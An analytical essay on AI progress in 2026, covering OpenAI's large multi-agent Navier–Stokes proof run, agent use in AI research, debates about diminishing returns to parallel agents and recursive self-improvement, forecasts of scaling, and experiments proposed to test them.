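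OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That fits the token count of about 300 billion across all the problems, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The agents wrote about 130 billion of those tokens for Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at the same prices, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

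The 130 billion tokens average 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents, slightly more than the longest single-agent runs that McFadyen and colleagues tested. One agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to write all 130 billion. The run probably used little compute compared with training. OpenAI has not published the size of its model, but a model the size of Trinity Large would use about 0.25% of its pretraining compute to write that many tokens, not counting the compute for tokens the agents read.

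The agents also sent 2.7 million messages about the problem, roughly 270 each. Even at 100 tokens a message, each agent would have had to read 270 million tokens to read them all, about 20 times what it wrote. Most messages must have reached only a few agents, or the agents must have ignored most of what they received.

### What the team contributed

OpenAI has not reported a run on Navier–Stokes with one agent, or a hundred, using the same model and the same number of tokens. It describes the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and the model improved while the agents were working. Using a larger team of agents could therefore have contributed a lot to the result or very little.

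The Euler run is the nearest thing to a comparison. It used about 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would have used 880,000, though the actual total was lower because many agents joined late. If the Euler group started with the others, OpenAI had only about 38 hours left after seeing its solution. A hundred agents were enough to solve a hard open problem, and their answer then helped the larger group, so part of the success came from doing the work in the right order.

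OpenAI spent the other 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and its announcement reports a solution to only one of them, Euler. It moved agents away from the rest, so they weren't fairly tested. But with so few solutions reported, one large team's success is weak evidence of how often such teams succeed.

The agents also had a good starting point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the solution relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had found a way to build a singularity by adding up an infinite sequence of smooth solutions. Each solution needed only a smooth outside force, but the sum of those forces was not smooth, which the prize problem does not allow. The remaining task was to find a sequence whose combined force was smooth, which was still very difficult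 but much narrower than the original question.

Two other researchers, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, came close without any known use of a large team of agents. They used models from several companies, including OpenAI. By Buckmaster's account, progress was slow for most of a year, but by 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof of a singularity for the Euler equations with an outside force. They say they also have an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. Rumours about their work prompted OpenAI's effort.

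How much that work helped OpenAI is disputed. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster's statement suggests that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to the work the pair did with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it before publication, and notes that its Euler proof covers a fluid with no outside force. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule that out. If the data did help, some of the credit would shift from the run to the training data, which would give no more reason to think the number of agents mattered.

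There is still good reason to think the large number of agents helped. Suppose each agent working alone had a one in 10,000 chance of finding the proof. At least one of ten agents would then find it 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 agents would find it 63% of the time. One success is enough because a proof checker can identify it. Real agents share ideas and make related mistakes, so the true figures would differ.

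The large team saved time, but nobody has shown whether a smaller team of the same agents would have found the proof within a few months.

### Agents in OpenAI's own research

Most AI research has no proof checker, so it is a harder test of large-scale agent use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked.

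Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fitted a trend to the spending figures. Research output has not grown nearly that fast. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but also that it had much more compute for experiments than in 2025. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the bottleneck.

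Agents are getting better at the tasks they are given. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results of a follow-up that OpenAI released in November.

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished without human help. Doubling the length of a task lowered the October success rate by less than it would have if agents failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, in which case a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones. The kind of task mattered more. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

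### What 124 times the tokens bought

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), uses OpenAI's data to argue that returns to agents diminish sharply. By Naam's figures, token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Neither figure appears in OpenAI's September text, so Naam presumably read them from its charts. OpenAI counts experiments per *active experimenter*, which would miss any gain from researchers who began running experiments because agents made it easier.

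If experiments grow as a power of tokens, the two figures give an exponent of

$$\frac{\ln 1.6}{\ln 124} \approx 0.10$$

so that doubling the tokens yields only 7% more experiments. That looks terrible, but the starting point exaggerates it. If tokens and running time grew together over the same period, the 3.1 agent-days per human day in August would have been only 0.025 before the 124-fold increase. Humans and agents together would then have gone from 1.025 days of work to 4.1, a fourfold increase. The exponent for total labour would be

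$$\frac{\ln 1.6}{\ln 4} \approx 0.34$$

This correction is rough, because an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. It still shows that most of the 124 comes from agents having done almost nothing at the start.

Amdahl's law suggests another explanation. If agents instantly did 37.5% of the work involved in running an experiment, researchers would run 1.6 times as many experiments. Using more tokens could not raise that figure until the agents could do more of the work. If this explanation is right, the 1.6 mostly reflects what agents could do in mid-2026, and it should rise as their success rates do.

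Neither calculation measures the value of the experiments. The count includes pointless runs and leaves out the week an agent may save by spotting a bug before a run starts. Experiments also need chips, which more tokens do not provide. In August, new security rules forced OpenAI to cut the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, and when chips are short, agents can't raise the number of experiments much, however good they are.

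### Naam's case against very large teams

Naam accepts that agents working in parallel make AI faster, because they can solve many problems at once. But he claims that they add much less to what he calls intelligence, the ability to solve harder problems. Gains in this ability diminish very quickly in experiments and may stop altogether. He therefore doubts that even millions or billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

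In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he could be doing the same, and that he would like more data on large teams.

Models of runaway progress usually assume that the rate of research grows as a power of the number of researchers:

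$$\text{research per year} \propto N^{\lambda}$$

Here $N$ is the number of researchers or agents, and $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how well they work in parallel. At $\lambda = 1$, twice as many agents do twice as much research. $\lambda$ is lower when agents duplicate work or wait for one another. The table shows how many times as much research a team does as one agent.

| $\lambda$ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1 billion agents |
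|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 billion |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 2 million |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 7.9 |

The effect of a small difference in $\lambda$ grows from negligible at ten agents to enormous at a billion. To compare the models with experiments, Naam scales each curve so that its gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. On that scale, a curve with $\lambda = 0.4$ has gained 3.5 units at 100 agents and about 2,600 at a billion. A curve that rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in agents has gained 2 units at 100 agents and 9 at a billion. Naam is right that the two kinds of curve lead to completely different futures, but nobody has run a billion agents, so almost all of the difference is extrapolated.

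The comparison also mixes two quantities. $\lambda$ describes how much research gets done per year, which can grow without limit, while most experiments with teams measure a score that can't exceed 100%. In *Agensh*, 128 agents passed 28.8% of the tests and one agent passed 19.3%. Fitting a power law to these results gives an exponent of 0.08. Even if the 128 agents had passed every test, the exponent would have been only 0.34. Low exponents from such tests are therefore weak evidence that $\lambda$ is low. It would be better to measure how much sooner a larger team reaches the same result, and Naam himself says speed is where agents help.

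### When research feeds on itself

Speed matters in these models because faster research produces better software, which allows more agents to run on the same chips. *the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes one model's condition for progress to accelerate. The condition depends on $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling comes faster than the last if $r$ is above 1, but progress slows if $r$ is below 1 unless the supply of chips grows.

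To see where $\lambda$ comes in, let $R$ be cumulative research, counted after the losses from working in parallel. Software efficiency is then proportional to $R^r$, and with a fixed stock of chips so is the number of agents. Research is added at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dt} \propto N^{\lambda} \propto R^{\lambda r}$$

Progress accelerates if $\lambda r$ is greater than 1. With $\lambda = 0.4$, that requires each doubling of research to double efficiency more than 2.5 times. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it requires more than ten doublings of efficiency, which is hard to believe.

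A lower $\lambda$ does not automatically weaken the feedback, though, because past growth is mostly evidence about the product of $\lambda$ and $r$. Suppose the number of human researchers and software efficiency had doubled together every few years. That record would fit $\lambda = 1$ and $r = 1$ as well as $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r = 2$, and both pairs put the feedback exactly at the threshold. But a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers would immediately multiply the pace of research by 100 in the first case and by 10 in the second. Someone who estimated the product from past growth can therefore accept much of Naam's evidence about parallel work without changing their long-run conclusion.

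That defence assumes agents work together as well as the human researchers in the historical record did. Copies of one model share many of their errors, so their $\lambda$ could well be lower. But copies can also pass on files and results more easily than people can. No one has measured either effect well in research.

The modeller quoted on LessWrong was also less confident than Naam's charts might suggest. They put the probability of accelerating progress from software alone at about 65%, and did not expect it to continue indefinitely. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want more experiments. More experiments seem warranted, because the answer depends so much on one exponent that nobody has measured for AI research.

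### Better models and checkable research

Noah Smith, the economics blogger who republished Naam's essay, replied in its introduction that the argument may not matter much while the underlying models keep improving so quickly, with or without teams. Results on search tasks support this, since replacing Kimi K2.5 with its successor raised the BrowseComp score more than the swarm had. What AI can do in 2030 may well depend more on the quality of each agent than on the number of agents.

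But the reply leaves out how better models are developed. If developers increasingly rely on agents to find better methods, low returns to parallel research would also make each agent improve more slowly. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. Progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns as long as spending grows quickly enough.

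In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) is much more optimistic than Naam about how well agents will do AI research. Current systems can solve well-defined mathematical problems but have shown little ability to invent new theories. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because companies mainly need methods that make training cheaper or models better, not deep theory. A persistent agent that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be very valuable. Patel also reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

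If Patel is right about the nature of the work, the distinction between speed and ability matters much less. A thousand small improvements, each of which a single agent could find, could add up to a much better model, and a large team would find them sooner. Naam's argument is strongest if progress depends on a few ideas that no current agent can find.

The weak point in Patel's comparison is that a new training method is harder to check than a proof. GPT-6 Astra wrote out and verified the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, which left little doubt that it was correct. Testing a new training method requires a training run, and small runs can be misleading. Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement-learning methods looked better early on but levelled off at lower performance, and other methods help only at large scale. Ten thousand agents can suggest ten thousand improvements in an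 afternoon, but a company can test only a few of them on a frontier model.

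## What researchers expect and what would prove them wrong

Forecasters who accept the same scaling data still disagree about how AI will progress. Some expect training to keep improving models at least as fast as it did in 2026. Others expect limits on money, electricity or data to slow progress. Still others think the current approach needs new ideas, or expect most gains to come from agents and longer reasoning. Most published results fit more than one of these views, but a few experiments that a large laboratory could easily afford would help show which is right.

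### Training keeps improving models, perhaps faster

Pachocki, Kaplan and Amodei all hold some version of this view. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks another burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. According to 机器之心, Kaplan forecasts that even a developer that set no limit on its own pace might stay at the frontier without using more than $10^{26}$ FLOP on any single training run. Faisal reports that Amodei has proposed that laboratories keep each new frontier model out of AI research for a set number of days after training it. Amodei presumably expects such models to speed up research.

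All three work for companies that benefit when people believe AI will keep improving. But they are also asking for limits on their own products, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would help its competitors.

These researchers assume that better methods will keep lowering loss, that lower loss will keep making models more useful, and that AI will help find those methods sooner. Kaplan writes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A forecast of lower loss is therefore only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do.

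Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce research results. Their success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to about the maximum fifteen months later. But a reproduced result is easier to check than a new one, and someone else has already had the idea behind it.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated in spring 2026 how much this help speeds up research. Anthropic's researchers said that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive at the median, and Mythos Preview about four times as productive. Todd thought these figures were too high, because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. He preferred an estimate of 1.6 times by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Because research also needs compute, Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold productivity gain would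 speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. Anthropic likewise estimated that a fourfold productivity gain would less than double the pace of progress.

Both conversions fit a simple rule in which the pace of progress grows as productivity to the power of about 0.4:

$$1.6^{0.39} \approx 1.2, \qquad 4^{0.39} \approx 1.7$$

METR's tentative October estimate is that AI help caused about 80% of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. That would mean AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. Under the same rule, Anthropic's researchers would have to be about 4.5 times as productive with AI as without it. This is close to what they said about Mythos Preview and far above Greenblatt's figure, so either AI became much more helpful within months or one of the estimates is wrong.

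The weakest assumption is that the advances of 2026 can be repeated. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes the sudden drop in OpenAI's loss to its recovery from failed pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. gw estimates that the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra came five to six months after Spud, which left enough time for a very large training run, since outsiders think one takes three or four months. On this account, OpenAI applied the research it had saved up and then used chips it already had for a few larger runs. It could not do this again in 2027 because it would have used up both.

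OpenAI's next releases should show whether gw is right. Pachocki expects models to reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761. When a released model reaches 0.70 depends on which past pace of improvement continues.

| Pace of decline in loss | Period in which OpenAI's loss fell at that pace | Released model reaches 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 a year | After February 2026 | April 2027 |
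| 0.066 a year | Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra | October 2027 |
| 0.022 a year | 2022 to February 2026 | August 2029 |

OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732, has already covered almost half the distance, so the slowest pace looks unlikely. A deliberate pause could delay a release, though, so the date OpenAI finishes training the model would be a better test than the release date.

### Money, power or data slow it down

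Epoch AI and Nesov expect the scaling formulas to keep holding, but they expect growth in compute to slow, probably around 2030, unless revenue keeps up. Ord shares their doubts about spending.

Revenue has so far kept up with costs, although the case for a slowdown assumes that it can't. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing about eightfold a year in early 2026. Nesov estimates that the cost of the largest training systems has been growing 2.35-fold a year.

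Total revenue growth sped up largely because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total, while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold. Todd asks whether Anthropic will slow to OpenAI's pace now that it has less market share left to win. Even threefold growth would outpace the cost of training systems for a while. But starting from $47 billion in May 2026, it would bring Anthropic's yearly revenue to about $1.3 trillion by May 2029, more than any company earns today. A slowdown around then is likely unless AI has greatly changed the economy.

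Todd also watches the price of renting chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. The rise is compatible with a chip shortage, but also with accelerating AI progress, because better models make the chips they run on more valuable. Todd puts the rent of an H100 at around $2 an hour and estimates that it can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If such workers could replace office staff at $50 an hour, companies would bid far more for the chip.

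Kaplan's forecast challenges this view more directly than revenue does. If frontier models keep needing less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, limits a thousand times higher hardly matter for a single run. But finding better methods also takes compute. If methods improve more slowly once total compute stops growing quickly, Kaplan's forecast and the expected slowdown can both be right. The case for a slowdown would fail if methods kept improving at the 2026 pace for several years while a company's total compute barely grew.

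### Scaling needs new ideas

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the slow death of scaling* that compute has become a poor guide to progress (summarised in Dubach, 2026, *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*). She notes that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Over two years of submissions to a public leaderboard, small models increasingly beat older, larger ones. She also points out that scaling laws predict pretraining loss reliably but performance on real tasks only erratically.

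Parameters are only half of training compute, however. By their developers' figures, Llama-3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

$$6 \times (180 \times 10^9) \times (3.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Llama-3 8B beat Falcon with 4% of the parameters but about a fifth of the compute. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts the opposite result, with Falcon's loss 0.11 above the floor and Llama-3 8B's 0.20 above it. Better data and methods evidently outweighed the fivefold difference in compute.

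That supports Hooker's claim that methods matter, but it doesn't show that compute has stopped helping. Testing that requires comparing models built in the same way. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was clearly better than the 8-billion-parameter version, which trained on the same amount of text. Hooker and Kaplan both think you can infer less about a model from its training compute than you once could, but they disagree about whether today's laboratories will keep finding better methods quickly or need to change direction.

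Others want a more fundamental change. Ilya Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that the field had to return to an "age of research", and that scaling up a hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform everything. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, calls language models a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence. He works instead on world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview that language models imitate people and cannot keep learning from the results of their own actions.

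These statements predate the large drop in loss and the mathematical results of 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's argument, which Dubach also reports, has held up less well. Marcus argued that the leaps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 were obvious, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was so small that it took careful measurement to see. But GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI roughly equates five points with a doubling in the length of tasks a model can complete, which implies that GPT-5 could complete tasks nearly 30 times as long as GPT-4 could.

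Sutton's point about learning is harder to dismiss. The saved files and feedback that helped ByteDance's agents may be enough for many jobs, but at least one model had nearly stopped improving after 12 hours. If agents kept getting better at an unfamiliar job for months without retraining, that would be strong evidence against Sutton's view.

Sutskever's claim should be testable before long. Nesov projects that the largest model of 2029 will take $8 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP to train, about 160 times as much as Grok 4. If a model trained with that much compute and familiar methods could do most kinds of research that current models can't, Sutskever would have been wrong about the benefit of scale. But no developer will keep its methods unchanged for three years, so the effect of scale will be hard to isolate.

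### Agents and inference become the main source of gains

The people who expect the most from agents tend to be those building them, such as Moonshot AI and ByteDance. Among independent commentators, Dwarkesh Patel makes one of the strongest cases for persistent agents in AI research. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is the most impressive example.

A good argument for this view is that OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to o3, and three successive Claude Sonnet models, improved substantially with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

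But these comparisons are much better evidence for RL than for adding agents to an unchanged model. The Navier–Stokes result has a similar weakness as evidence for adding agents, because the agents ran a new, stronger model.

Todd considers but does not adopt a more ambitious version of the argument. An agent that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks may need no new skill to work for several months, in which case time horizons should grow faster and faster. One of Todd's readers objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks can't automatically lead a large project for years. METR's current tasks are too short to settle this disagreement. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, but with these tasks METR could establish only that it was at least 16 hours.

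A fairer test of the general view would be to measure progress while base models stay at a fixed loss. In Ivanov's data, open-weight models made about half of their progress without a reduction in loss. If the same were true of closed laboratories, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. People who expect agents and inference to dominate should predict a much smaller slowdown.

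### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, don't fit neatly into any of these groups. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving, but think that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than AI's abilities will. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

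That gap matters for every forecast here, because reinforcement learning, repeated attempts and large teams all work best when something can check the answers. One sign to watch is whether models learn to design useful AI evaluations. In November, METR's staff judged their designs borderline at best. If the designs become routinely useful during 2027, the gap will look more like a delay than a lasting limit.

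Kapoor and colleagues could be right about AI's effect on society even if they are wrong about this gap. A company may take years to reorganise around a system that can already do its work. Slow productivity growth would therefore not show that scaling had stopped, and their main thesis could still be right even if benchmark scores rose quickly.

### What surveys of researchers can tell

The survey most often cited against scaling was run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI research, and dates from March 2025. It had 475 respondents, mostly academics, and found that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The wording leaves open whether reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and teams of agents count as current approaches. Respondents could also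 expect large gains from scaling and still answer "unlikely", because those gains could fall well short of general intelligence.

In an earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts, forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. In autumn 2023, the group asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Both surveys predate the 2026 results, and neither covered whether adding agents can make up for less training.

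In a more recent but very small survey from spring 2026, Anthropic asked 18 of its researchers whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance after three more months of work on the tools around it. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the respondents. The survey is evidence that opinion inside one company changed quickly, but 13 of the 18 gave neither answer.

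### Tests that would separate the views

The compute used to run a team of agents could replace training compute, multiply its benefit, or add only a limited improvement. Experiments that change one factor at a time would give different results in each case.

| Test | Agents replace training | Agents multiply its value | Agents add a limited bonus | Published data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more agents, each with its own token budget | The score keeps rising until it passes a stronger model's | The score rises faster for a stronger model | The score levels off | Up to 128 agents, with shrinking gains |
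| Same total tokens, split among more agents | Large teams do at least as well as one agent | The best team size grows with the model's ability | One agent or a small team does best | Several tests, but few with equal tokens |
| A better model in the same team | The gap between models narrows | The gap widens | The gap stays about the same | Mixed results from small samples |
| Loss plotted against training compute | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No such plot from OpenAI or Anthropic |
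| The same team tests without a verifier | The gain stays large | A stronger model keeps more of the gain | Little gain remains | Voting levels off, but dividing the work can still help |

The first test also adds compute, so the second is the fairer test of teamwork. Existing results from such tests hint that the gains do not multiply, because better models needed fewer agents or attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the newest models they tested did better on difficult mathematics with one long run than with ten short ones. Kim and colleagues found that debating teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving at a smaller size than teams of the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash.

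Putting a better model into the same team gives the clearest comparison, because it takes only four scores:

$$\Delta = (S_{\text{strong, team}} - S_{\text{strong, alone}}) - (S_{\text{weak, team}} - S_{\text{weak, alone}})$$

$\Delta$ is positive when a team helps the stronger model more, which makes better training more valuable, and negative when it helps the weaker model more, as it would if agents replaced training. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Sander and colleagues, a team of five added 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 0.8 for GPT-5-nano, so $\Delta$ was +4.4 points. On web research, by contrast, models with quite different individual scores scored almost the same when they worked in teams.

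Neither result is reliable. If each score is a success rate on $n$ tasks and the four scores are independent, the standard error of $\Delta$ can be as large as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the 89 tasks in the Terminal-Bench experiment, that is up to about 11 points, more than twice the measured effect. Using the same tasks for all four scores usually reduces the error, but probably not enough to make either result reliable. With 400 tasks, the standard error would be at most 5 points.

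An experiment of that size is feasible. If two models each attempted 400 tasks, once alone and once in a team of ten, there would be 1,600 runs. With a total of 10 million tokens per run, at GPT-6 Astra's public price of about $50 per million tokens written, each run would cost $500 and the whole experiment about $800,000, excluding the tokens that agents read. Most university groups couldn't afford this, but it is only a fraction of what OpenAI's run on Navier–Stokes would have cost at the same prices. Adding teams of 100 would show whether the gain levels off as teams grow.

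Success rates can mislead when a single model already scores near 100%, because a team then has little left to improve. Another useful measure is how many tokens a team of weaker models needs to match one stronger model. Enough tokens will always close the gap if agents can replace training, but not beyond a certain gap if agents add only a limited bonus. On EdgeBench, extra time let GPT-5.4 match an earlier score of Opus 4.8, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro stalled well below it. Those were single agents, and nobody has published the same comparison for large teams.

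Repeating the experiment without a verifier would show whether the results apply to ordinary research and management. Adding agents to a majority vote hardly improves the results after the first few, but centralised teams did much better than single agents at financial analysis, where they had no program to check their answers. Dividing up the reading seems to help even when nobody can check the conclusion. A good test would therefore include both tasks that split into parts and tasks that depend on one difficult judgement. Human experts would grade the answers without knowing which came from a team.

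Plotting loss against compute would help decide between gw's and Kaplan's accounts of 2026. It would not settle the question about agents, which play no direct part in a base model's loss. If OpenAI's recent models used far more compute than their predecessors and lie on the old curve, larger runs explain the improvement, and progress will slow when growth in compute slows. If they lie well below the old curve, better methods explain it. McCandlish's statement that most Claude models of 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP supports better methods as the explanation at Anthropic. There is no comparable figure for OpenAI. Todd guessed that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about five times larger than earlier models because its price was about five times theirs, which would make scale part of the explanation at Anthropic too.

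OpenAI could produce this chart by adding one number to each of the 13 points it has already published. The chart may become less informative if laboratories agree to limit loss. Kaplan warns that developers could then move next-token prediction into the RL stage, where measuring the base model would not detect it.
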